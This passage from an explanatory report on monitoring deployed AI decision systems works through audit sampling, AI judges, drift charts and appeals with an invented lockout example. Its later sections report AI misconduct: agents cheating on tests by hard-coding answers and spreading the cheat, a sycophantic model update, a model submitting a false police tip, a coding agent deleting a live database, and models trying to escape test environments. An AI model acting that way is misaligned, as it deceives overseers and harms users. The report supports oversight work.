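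Mozer warns against applying a single correction to groups on which the model errs differently. Suppose the company compares two versions of its system, and the reviewer is more lenient towards the new one. A single correction for both would make the new version appear to have improved, and extra human checks wouldn't remove the bias. The company should estimate a separate correction for each version, and start again whenever the reviewer changes.

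Choi and colleagues tested how often an imperfect AI judge saves human work. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers to exam questions, making 56 pairs and 413,562 judgements. The researchers estimated each model's accuracy from the judge's verdicts, correcting for how often the judge accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones. They compared the number of human labels needed to measure those two rates with the number needed to estimate accuracy by checking answers directly.

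Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, each human label was worth 1.45 labels used without a judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but each human label was worth only a quarter of a label used without a judge. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will look accurate if most answers are right, even if it can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On a second set of questions, which included images, using a judge saved no human labels for any pair.

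These results come from multiple-choice questions with known answers, and results on live decisions could be better or worse. Choi and colleagues used the human labels only to calibrate the judge. Methods that also use those labels as direct evidence of the failure rate are less affected by a bad judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, ruling out error rates that the human labels make implausible. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried, roughly what 40% more human labels would achieve. The gain was largest when labels were scarce. If the limits they set on the judge's error rates are wrong, the estimate has a small bias.

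Corrections based on a judge's error rates are very delicate when errors are rare. For the invented company, the calculation is

(flag rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate) = (0.4083% − 0.4000%) / (83% − 0.4%) = 0.01%

If the company put the false-positive rate at 0.39%, it would estimate about 440 errors a day instead of 200, and at 0.41% it would estimate a negative number. Pinterest has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. When one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags one good post in 1,000, about half of the apparent violations are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its model mainly to avoid false positives.

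### When the human checkers are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Suppose checkers wrongly judge one good action in 1,000 to be a serious error. In 30,000 random checks, they would report about 30 false errors along with three real ones, and the company would estimate 2,200 wrongful lockouts a day. To fix this, a second person can recheck the 33 reported errors, which takes only five and a half hours at ten minutes each.

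Errors that checkers overlook are harder to find. If they overlook one in five, only about one in 50,000 of the actions they pass is a serious error, so double-checking a sample of those actions will almost never find one. The company has to measure its checkers' catch rate with planted cases, as it does for the AI reviewer. If they catch 80%, it should divide the number of errors they find by 0.8. Choi and colleagues note that a larger audit can't remove the uncertainty in this correction, so past a certain point the company learns more by testing its checkers than by checking more actions.

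Second checks should be blind, because a person who sees the first checker's verdict or the AI reviewer's is likely to agree too readily, as the data analysts did with their coding agent. Pinterest compares its labelling model with the majority vote of three people before it publishes a new measure. If three checkers each misjudge 10% of hard cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority misjudges about 2.8%. Voting doesn't help if all three lack the same fact, such as the customer's call to support that morning.

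Even careful checkers can disagree. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which an AI judge agreed with people just over 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. That research compared open-ended answers, which are more a matter of taste than account lockouts are. If experienced checkers still disagree after discussing a case, the company's definition of a serious error is probably unclear, and the company should settle it before measuring anything. It could also report two estimates, one counting the disputed cases as errors and the other counting them as correct decisions.

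The overall agreement rate is a poor measure of checking quality when errors are rare. Two checkers who approve everything without reading it will agree 100% of the time. The company should instead take the cases that at least one checker called an error and measure how often the other did too.

Checking one model against another can't replace human review. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, used an AI judge to decide whether summaries were faithful to their sources. A second AI judge agreed with it 88% of the time, and the researchers left human review for later. The agreement shows that the verdicts weren't arbitrary, but both judges could have made the same mistakes.

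### Dividing a fixed number of daily checks

There is no standard way to divide the work. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions. For a company that can afford 1,000 checks a day and has its reviewer look only at locks, a reasonable division might be:

| Checks a day | Drawn from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | The 9,795 locks that the reviewer passed | Count the reviewer's misses |
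| 100 | The 205 locks that it flagged | Find the share of flags that are real |
| 200 | All 2 million actions | Measure common errors and find unexpected ones |
| 100 | Actions that someone has already checked | Blind second checks |
| 50 | Planted cases | Measure the checkers' catch rate |

If the checkers make no mistakes, after one day this gives an estimate of 200 wrongful lockouts, with a standard error of about 25. After a month, the company would know the number of missed errors to within about 13%. The statistics are the same as before, and nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing that only locks can cause this error. An operator should therefore look for such rules before trying more elaborate estimators.

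The company could arrive at its own division as follows:

1. Reserve a fixed share for the random sample of all actions, and never reduce it to investigate something more urgent.
2. Split the remaining actions into groups that probably have different error rates, using the type of action and the reviewer's verdict. Harms that matter more, such as handing an account to a thief, may need groups of their own.
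3. Run a pilot to get a rough error rate for each group. Choi and colleagues checked ten cases per group and added half a case to the count, so that a group with no errors wouldn't appear to have a rate of exactly zero. With rare errors, ten is far too few, and the company might need several weeks of checks.
4. Divide the checks between the groups by Neyman's rule. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the idea to several AI models with different costs, and direct human labels to the cases on which the models leave the most uncertainty.
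5. Weight the results back to all actions, then correct them for the checkers' own error rates. Keep the pilot's results separate from the later ones in this calculation. Choi and colleagues explain that simply pooling them can bias the estimate, because the pilot determined how many later checks each group received.
6. Recalculate the division every month or so, and whenever the system or the reviewer changes.

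The company will also want to look at the estimate every day and act as soon as it seems too high. An ordinary 95% range isn't designed for this, because each check is another chance of a misleading result, and over a year of daily checks the range is likely to miss the true value at least once. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method whose ranges remain valid whenever the user decides to stop. In simulations, the ranges stayed valid even when all the AI judges failed together on about 8% of cases, because validity depends on choosing cases for human audit at random, not on the judges' accuracy. Bad judges only increased the number of human checks the method needed.

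The 200 random checks will seem wasteful in most months. Even if a year's 73,000 checks found no errors of a certain kind, there could still be as many as about 82 such errors a day. But only the random checks could reveal that the company's groups are wrong. For example, a password reset sent to an email address that the customer no longer uses may also lock that customer out, and nobody would find that error by checking account locks.

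## Finding faults that show only across many decisions

People who check an audit sample judge one decision at a time. Some faults can pass that check every time because each decision looks reasonable, and the harm comes from how many decisions there are, how they change over months, or how they affect one another.

### Harm that no single decision reveals

Suppose 200,000 of the invented company's daily actions involve customers with prepaid phones, who are no more likely than anyone else to be thieves. About 0.4% of all the system's actions are locks, so it should lock about 800 of these customers' accounts a day. It locks 900, because the prepaid phone decides some borderline cases. A checker who read all 900 cases would find some sign of theft in each, and couldn't tell which 100 accounts would have stayed unlocked if the customer had used a different phone.

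The fault does show in the counts. A daily count that averages 800 varies by about 28, so 100 extra locks are suspicious after a day and unmistakable after a month. The comparison is valid only if the two groups carry the same risk. To confirm that the phone is the cause, the company can reuse a method from its pre-release tests and change only the type of phone in copies of real cases.

Other harms are too small to count as errors. An unnecessary question that takes ten seconds of each customer's time wastes about 5,600 hours a day across 2 million actions, and nobody reports it. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how incident reports can capture harm spread over thousands of people when no single person may be able to observe it.

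One wrong decision can also lead to others. Suppose the system treats a device as suspect once it has locked an account on it. If it wrongly locks a father's account, it becomes more likely to lock his daughter's, because she uses the same tablet. If each wrongful lock causes an average of 0.5 more, 200 original errors grow to 400 in total (200 + 100 + 50 and so on). If each causes 0.9 more, they grow to 2,000. A checker who reads the same record as the system will approve the later locks, because the record links the device to a theft. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar danger in AI systems with a stored memory, which can later treat misleading content as established knowledge. They also warn that people who judge a long interaction turn by turn can miss where it is heading.

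A slow shift is also hard to notice, because each month's change can be too small to measure reliably. If wrongful lockouts rise by 3% a month, they double in two years, but the first month's rise is only six errors a day, about the size of the uncertainty when the company compares two monthly estimates. The company should therefore compare each month with a fixed starting month as well as with the month before. Christiano's worry about harm that arrives in thousands of tiny steps applies here on a small scale. The abstract of Hatch's talk *Adapt or Drift* (2026), given at the software conference QCon San Francisco, describes how organisations under sustained pressure can also move slowly towards failure while they still appear to work normally. The invented company might, for example, cut its random checks a little every quarter because they rarely find anything.

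### Why copies of one model don't spread risk

To see why common-mode failure, in which one fault causes many identical errors, matters, suppose that each person or machine that handles account actions has a 1 in 100 chance of misunderstanding some rule, and that the misunderstanding makes 1 in 100 of that handler's actions wrong.

If 2,080 clerks do the work, about 21 of them will have misunderstood the rule. Each gets about ten of the day's 960 actions wrong, so customers suffer about 200 errors every day. If one model does the work, there is a 99% chance of no errors from this cause and a 1% chance of 20,000 a day. The average is 200 either way, but the clerks' total hardly varies, and the model's worst day is a hundred times worse. Running the model as a thousand copies changes nothing, since all of them misunderstand the same rule. (Clerks can share a mistake too, for example if their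 training manual is wrong.)

Harm can also grow faster than the number of errors. The company's limit would stop the system at 10,000 account locks a day, but a support team that can restore 300 accounts a day would need more than a month to reverse that many.

The same problem arises across companies. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that developers build many products on a few general-purpose models, so a defect in one model can spread to every product built on it. Kolt compares this with a 2017 breach in which a single weakness in widely used software exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers.

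Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that widespread use of unsafe AI makes such events likely enough to prepare for, and that market incentives won't produce that preparation. If an AI tool writes insecure software, much of the loss falls on people who use the software and may never have heard of the tool. Each may lose too little to sue, even when the total is enormous. The tool's developer pays only a fraction of the cost and so invests too little in preventing the harm.

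Kolt's article addresses regulators, but two of its recommendations also apply to operators. One is to use safeguards whose failures are uncorrelated. When the invented company's system and its AI reviewer both misjudge a new phone, a second reviewer built on the same model may misjudge it too, but the hourly limit on locks, which is a few lines of ordinary code, will still work.

The other is to give more weight to the worst case than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. The clerks and the model make the same number of errors on average. Under a "maximin" rule, the company would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the clerks. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Kolt reserves that rule for risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and accepts that restricting a technology has drawbacks too. A strict maximin rule would be a mistake for the company,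 because the clerks cost tens of millions of dollars a year and a limit on locks removes much of the difference in worst outcomes. Kolt also relies more on comparisons with financial crises, pandemics and cyberattacks than on AI disasters of that size. This is hard to avoid because such AI disasters haven't happened yet, but the comparisons don't show how likely they are.

The company could also divide its customers at random between two models from different developers. A fault in one model would then affect only half the customers, though the company would be about twice as likely to have a fault somewhere. The benefit would be smaller than this suggests, since different models share many errors. But the company could also compare the two models continuously. If one began locking 5 accounts in 1,000 while the other still locked 4, staff would know within hours that one of them had changed.

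### Six kinds of monitoring

No one can list every such fault in advance, so an operator has to monitor the system in several ways. Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 that included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. Their report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

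| Kind of monitoring | What the invented company would watch | A difficulty that practitioners named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Error rates and drift | Few reliable right answers to compare with |
| Operational | Delays, timeouts and lost records | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | How customers and staff respond | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
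| Security | Thieves' attempts to fool the system | Systems that may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Rules on automated decisions | Laws that are complicated and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects on whole groups of customers | Incident reports that miss widely spread harm |

Scattered logs cause the most trouble when a fault involves several decisions. At the invented company, records of the login, the lock, the reviewer's verdict and the customer's phone call may be in four separate systems. To trace a chain of locks through a family's tablet, an engineer has to join all four sets of records, which is easy only if every system uses the same case number. The order of events may be uncertain, because messages between machines take time and no one can capture the state of every machine at the same instant. Joining the records also builds a fuller picture of each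 customer, which is why workshop participants worried about privacy.

### Drift, with and without the right answers

Drift can start outside the system. For example, customers may buy a new phone that the system has never seen, and then thieves may buy it too, so that a login from it no longer means what it did last month. Drift can also start inside the system, such as when the supplier of the underlying model releases an update. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), which covers a panel of practitioners, lists "semantic and embedding drift" among the causes of significant errors in live systems. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a piece of text. If a company changes the model that produces its embeddings but keeps the old stored ones, it may compare numbers that no longer mean the same thing.

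Without the right answers, a company can still compare today's inputs with those of a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index. For each category of input, take the current share minus the old share, multiply by the natural logarithm of current share divided by old share, and add up the results. If the new phone's share of logins rises from 2% to 6%, the index is

(0.06 − 0.02) × ln(0.06/0.02) + (0.94 − 0.98) × ln(0.94/0.98) = 0.046

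By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the distribution is stable. The index would therefore raise no concern, although the system now receives 80,000 more actions a day from a phone model it may not handle correctly. A significance test has the opposite weakness. With 2 million actions, a rise from 2% to 2.05% is five times the standard error, so the test would report drift nearly every day, though most of it would be harmless.

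The company can also watch the system's outputs, such as the share of accounts it locks, but that share should rise during a wave of thefts. If thieves switch to a phone model that customers already use, the inputs may look the same even though their meaning has changed. Staff can use these comparisons to decide where to look, but can't establish from them that the system is getting worse.

That requires knowing the right answers, which according to Rao and colleagues are often late, costly or impossible to get. The audit sample supplies some of them. If the company directs most of its checks at locks, one day's estimate of 200 wrongful lockouts has a standard error of about 25, so a doubling would be clear the next morning. For harms that could be anywhere among the 2 million actions, the 200 daily random checks would take months to show a doubling.

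A replay set helps locate the cause. Each night the company runs the same 10,000 old cases, with settled answers, through the live system. If the score falls, the system has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the model without telling the company. If the score holds while the audit sample gets worse, the customers or the thieves have changed. The replay set can't detect the second kind of change by itself.

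### Charting the reviewer's flags

The company can count the flags every evening without anyone checking a case. When its reviewer looks at all 2 million actions, it raises about 8,166 flags a day, of which 166 are real errors. If flags are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √8,166, or 90. A control chart plots each day's count against limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average, here 7,896 and 8,436.

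Suppose serious errors double to 400 a day. The reviewer catches 332 instead of 166, so the average number of flags a day rises by 166 to 8,332. That rise is 1.8 standard deviations, well inside the limit. The daily count has about a one in eight chance of crossing the limit, so detection takes eight days on average, and about a quarter of the time the count will still not have crossed it after ten days. In eight days the system makes 1,600 extra errors, and about 270 of them get past the reviewer.

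Limits at two standard deviations would shorten the wait to just over two days but would also produce a false alarm of an increase about every six weeks.

A cumulative-sum chart does better because it adds up small excesses instead of judging each day alone. The company chooses an allowance of half the rise it wants to catch, which is 83 flags. Each day it takes the number of flags, subtracts 8,249 (the average plus the allowance), and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 250. With invented counts for the days around a doubling, the chart might run like this:

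| Day | Flags | Difference from 8,249 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last normal day | 8,120 | −129 | 0 |
| 1 | 8,290 | +41 | 41 |
| 2 | 8,395 | +146 | 187 |
| 3 | 8,300 | +51 | 238 |
| 4 | 8,380 | +131 | 369, alarm |

No single day came near 8,436. On average, this chart detects a doubling in a little under four days, compared with eight for the ordinary chart, and each falsely signals an increase about once in two years. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting the allowance at half the expected rise gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms. The time between false alarms varies a great deal, though. In a worked example from the statistics software company SigmaXL, a chart averages about 370 points between false alarms, but half the time the first comes within 255.

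Real flags are unlikely to be independent, since one wave of thefts can trigger hundreds of them. If the true standard deviation were 300, the ordinary chart would take about 140 days to detect the doubling and the cumulative chart about 25. The company should estimate the standard deviation from its own past counts rather than rely on the square root.

An alarm can also have other causes. If customers make 2% more requests, flags rise by 163, which looks just like a doubling of errors, so the company should chart flags as a share of actions. Even then, a rise in the reviewer's false-positive rate from 0.40% to 0.41% would add 200 flags with no change in the system.

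Choosing what to count matters more than choosing the chart. If the reviewer checks only locks, it raises about 200 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 14. The same 166 extra flags would then be a rise of nearly 12 standard deviations, which the simplest chart would show the same day. Even if the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of correct locks, the rise would still be more than six standard deviations.

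None of these charts helps when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the system. The reviewer then doesn't flag the extra errors, so the line stays flat.

### Complaints, appeals and silence

Customers have information that neither model has, so their complaints are most useful when the flags miss a fault. Suppose the reviewer lets through 34 wrongful lockouts a day and 60% of those customers appeal successfully. That gives about 20 upheld appeals a day. If a new fault adds 200 wrongful lockouts a day that the reviewer can't recognise, upheld appeals rise to about 140 a day, an increase that is obvious without a cumulative-sum chart.

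The company should watch both the number of overturned decisions and the share of appeals that succeed. If 20 of 80 appeals succeed, the share is 25%. If thieves then send in 320 more appeals that all fail, the share drops to 5%, though the system is making as many errors as before. Staff who work independently of the system should decide the appeals, because the same model would probably uphold its own mistakes.

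Some people never complain. In the earlier example, customers who use screen readers suffered 20 of the 218 wrongful lockouts a day. If 60% of the other customers wrongly locked out appeal, but only 10% of the screen-reader users can work the appeal form, the company will receive about 119 appeals a day from the others and two from the screen-reader users. The screen-reader users suffer 9% of the errors but file less than 2% of the appeals. Rao and colleagues report that people may stay silent because reporting is too much trouble or because they don't know they can. Workshop participants added that customers tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy.

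The company can also look for signs of wrongly locked-out customers who don't appeal by comparing, group by group, how many locked-out customers never come back. If 70% of locked-out customers usually return but only 30% of those who use screen readers do, either the system is catching an unusual number of thieves in that group or real customers are giving up. The weekly phone calls to customers who never appealed would help show which.

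Later outcomes, such as a theft that follows an approved change of address, can reveal errors that nobody could have seen at the time. If reports of theft arrive over 60 days, last week's decisions will tend to look better than those from two months ago, because many of the thefts that follow them have not yet been reported. The company should therefore compare decisions at the same age, for example by counting only the thefts reported within 14 days of each decision.

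### Summarising what nobody can read

A hundred complaints about one model of phone point to a fault in a way that a hundred unrelated complaints do not. Tools that group similar records can find such patterns without anyone reading every record. Usually, a language model briefly summarizes each record, software groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. Staff then see a list of the groups and their sizes. Anthropic uses one such tool, Clio, on conversations with its models.

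At the invented company, a new group called "locked after moving to a new phone", with 300 cases on Tuesday and none on Monday, would be worth an hour's investigation. But if the summaries repeat the system's own reasons for its locks, the tool may label the group "suspicious device", which is the mistaken reason that caused the errors. The summariser should therefore also get evidence from other sources, such as the appeal or the support call.

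Anthropic's researchers, whom Rao and colleagues cite, acknowledge that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A tool that hides any group of fewer than 50 customers protects people from identification, but it would show the 20 screen-reader users locked out each day only if it pooled at least three days of data.

Such summaries can also be incomplete. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, a page promoting a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, describes an employee who asked it to read every channel on incidents, support and product feedback. In about 50 minutes it reduced roughly 120 raw findings to 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones. When she told it to check its work, it found 15 more, so its first pass had missed at least 15 issues, or 29% of the 52 then known. She estimated that the job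 would have taken her at least a week, so the summary was useful, but a fault may exist even if such a list omits it.

### Agents that watch one component each

In 2026, Anthropic's engineers also set agents to watch a live system continuously. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, which overwhelmed the tools that store and combine code. The team built a replacement and gave individual components their own instance of Claude, called a "superfan", which could read the component's logs and measurements to look for anything strange. The engineers kept their ordinary alerts, but wrote that these seemed one-dimensional compared with superfans, which could detect subtle and new problems. They did not say how many problems the superfans found, missed or wrongly reported.

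*Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026), a software engineer's blog post about that passage, explains why the idea is attractive. General health measures applied to every service in a company are so noisy that staff tire of the alarms. Precise measures work better, but someone who knows the service has to write them. An agent can read the service's code and write measures for each change. Changes are worth watching closely because about 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, according to a Google estimate that Congdon cites.

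In Congdon's prototype, one agent writes a monitoring plan, a fixed program carries it out, and a second agent investigates whatever the program finds and can call a person. This gave cleaner signals at much lower cost than letting an agent do everything, and people can inspect the plan. Congdon says the prototype found faults in systems he didn't understand at all, but he publishes no measurements.

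The invented company could test such agents by planting faults, as it does with its reviewer. It should also expect false alarms to add up, since 40 agents that each raise one every 20 days will give staff two a day. If one agent watches only the login service and another only the locking service, each may find its service healthy and miss the chain of locks that passes between the two. At least one agent therefore needs to follow whole cases from start to finish.

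Monitors should also be unable to do harm. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when a software build or release fails. It can diagnose the problem and alert people, but it has read-only access, so it can't change anything.

### When faults spread between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up faults from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to cheat to pass the test and to report a task it couldn't complete. Cheating included writing code that recognised the test and returned its wrong answer.

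Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The record gave them both a method that worked and a sign that it was allowed. Signs of permission mattered even when there was no cheat to copy. When the instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

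Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing which code had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That last comparison could exaggerate the effect of neighbours, because a problem that invites cheating would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. But in the smaller experiments Vaid changed only what an agent saw, and cheating still rose steeply.

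An AI reviewer can judge almost every decision correctly and still fail to stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, a reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents helped more, and held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds. But when the record labeled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

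The results vary a lot by model and setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments, including the network experiments, used a single OpenAI model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, though, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on their next problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in live systems.

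These results undermine the common practice of estimating risk by testing agents one at a time. An operator who tested these agents that way would put the cheating rate at 7%, which would be badly wrong for the same agents in a team. The rule of three has the same weakness because it assumes that decisions are independent.

If the invented company's agents share notes on past cases, one agent might skip an identity check, close the case successfully and leave a note that others follow. The company should test its agents with realistic notes to read, including some bad ones. In live use, it should look for unusual shortcuts that appear in one agent's work and then in the work of agents that read the first agent's notes. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. It is still untested whether removing rejected work from the shared record would stop the copying,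 but the company could find out with a simple trial in which half its agents get a record without the rejected cases.

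## Stopping, undoing and repairing bad decisions

Finding a fault doesn't end the harm. The system goes on making the same errors until somebody stops it. If the fault appears all at once and stays constant, then

harm = decisions per day × excess error rate × correction time in days

Harm here means the number of extra serious errors a fault causes. The excess error rate is the error rate with the fault minus the usual rate. Suppose a fault raises the hypothetical system's error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The system then makes about 83 serious errors an hour, about 8 of which would have happened anyway. Over two months, it makes 120,000 serious errors, and the fault causes 108,000 of them.

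The company's cap of about 420 locks an hour would not catch this fault. The system normally locks about 333 accounts an hour, and the fault adds only 75, bringing the total to about 408.

The time that customers lose grows faster than the number of errors. If the company stops the fault after an hour and unlocks everyone at once, 75 extra customers will have waited half an hour on average, or 37.5 hours in total. If it takes 24 hours, 1,800 customers will have waited 12 hours on average, or 21,600 hours in total, which is 576 times as much lost time.

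### Where the time goes

Correction time consists of noticing the fault, confirming that it is real, deciding what to do and stopping it. Repair comes afterwards. It doesn't change the number of errors, but it determines how long people suffer from them. With invented times, the fault might go like this at two versions of the company:

| Part | Unprepared company | Prepared company |
|---|---|---|
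| Noticing | 24 hours, until appeals pile up | 1 hour, when the AI reviewer's flags jump |
| Confirming | 8 hours, while engineers join records from four systems | 1 hour, while four people read 24 flagged locks |
| Deciding | 12 hours, until a manager is free | 5 minutes, because the engineer on duty has the authority |
| Stopping | 24 hours, to rebuild the old version | 10 minutes, to change a setting |
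| Correction time | 68 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Extra wrongful lockouts | 5,100 | About 170 |

Better monitoring alone would not be enough for the unprepared company. Even if it noticed the fault instantly, the company would need 44 hours to stop it, and 3,300 more customers would lose access in that time. Repair would take even longer because the support team can restore only 300 accounts a day, and it needs 200 of those for the usual wrongful lockouts. Clearing 5,100 extra cases by hand would take 51 days.

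### Four documented cases

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

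Correction therefore took about five days, including three to notice the problem. That is fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI could restore the old model but could not withdraw advice that people had already followed.

Michigan took far longer. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud without human review. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports that the agency later re-examined 40,195 of these findings and reversed 85% of them. (The better-known figure of 93%, in *State review* (Michigan Public, 2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.) In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud.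 The accusation was still serious, because it brought penalties of up to four times the overpayment, wage seizures and sometimes criminal charges.

MiDAS made only about 60 of these findings a day. At an error rate of 85%, that adds up to about 34,000 wrongful findings over the 675 days that correction took. A few people could have read every case, so high volume can't explain the failure.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, quotes an early warning from a judge, who on 29 April 2014 blamed a fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency ran the system for another 465 days. If the errors came at a steady pace, more than two-thirds of them followed that ruling. An agency representative conceded the error in court, but each ruling settled only one person's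 appeal, and nobody with the power to stop the system acted on the warning.

Staff involvement did not prevent the errors either. Investigators took part in another 22,589 cases that the computer had flagged, and the agency reversed 44% of those findings. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that in 72% of the reversals made by May 2017 in cases with staff involvement, the agency had spread a person's quarterly pay evenly over the whole quarter. Someone who earned $3,000 in three weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $230 in each of the 13 weeks, including those spent on benefits. An investigator who followed the same rule would make the same mistake as the computer.

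In the third case, a test had real-world effects. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

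Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip did no known harm, but only because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

In the fourth case, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment on 24 April 2026 when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he alerted the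 hosting company, Railway, within 10 minutes, but that 30 hours later it still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

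| Case | From first bad decision to stop | Slowest part | Undone | Not undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days | Noticing, 3 days | The model's behaviour | Advice already followed |
| Michigan fraud findings | 675 days | Deciding, at least 465 days | Findings and penalties | Lost homes, bankruptcies |
| False police tip | One message; police told after 81 days | Noticing and reporting | Nothing needed undoing | Little, thanks to a spam filter |
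| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | Repair, 3 days | The data | A weekend of lost records for rental firms |

An error that is corrected quickly can still do considerable harm. The nine-second deletion disrupted dozens of working days, assuming each rental firm lost at least one day. The police tip, by contrast, did no harm during the weeks it sat in a spam folder. Correction time mattered most in Michigan, where the system made new errors every day.

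### Ways to stop a fault

An automatic stop is the fastest kind because it doesn't wait for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's model tests. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The invented company could set a stop that triggers when its reviewer raises too many flags. If the reviewer checks only locks, it raises about nine flags an hour, and the fault would add about 62. A stop set at 30 flags an hour would catch the fault within the first hour and would almost never go off by chance. A fault a quarter as large would usually leave the count below 30, so the company should also have a lower threshold that only alerts the engineer on duty.

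Deciding what the stop should do is harder. Turning off all locks would probably do more harm than the fault. It would prevent 83 wrongful lockouts an hour, but it would also leave open the stolen accounts that the system correctly locks, about 325 an hour. The company would exceed its daily limit of 100 open stolen accounts in under 20 minutes.

The company therefore needs a simpler fallback system. Here that could be a few lines of code that ask for a second proof of identity whenever the AI system would have locked an account. Some thieves will pass the check and some customers will fail it, but for a few hours it is better than either alternative. Michigan fell back on its staff. The agency kept MiDAS but said that from August 2015 only trained employees decided whether someone had committed fraud. That is practical for 60 cases a day but not for 2 million. An operator also has to verify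 that the stop worked. A lawyer for Michigan claimants disputed the agency's account nine months later, saying the agency was still deciding fraud cases automatically (Michigan Public, 2016).

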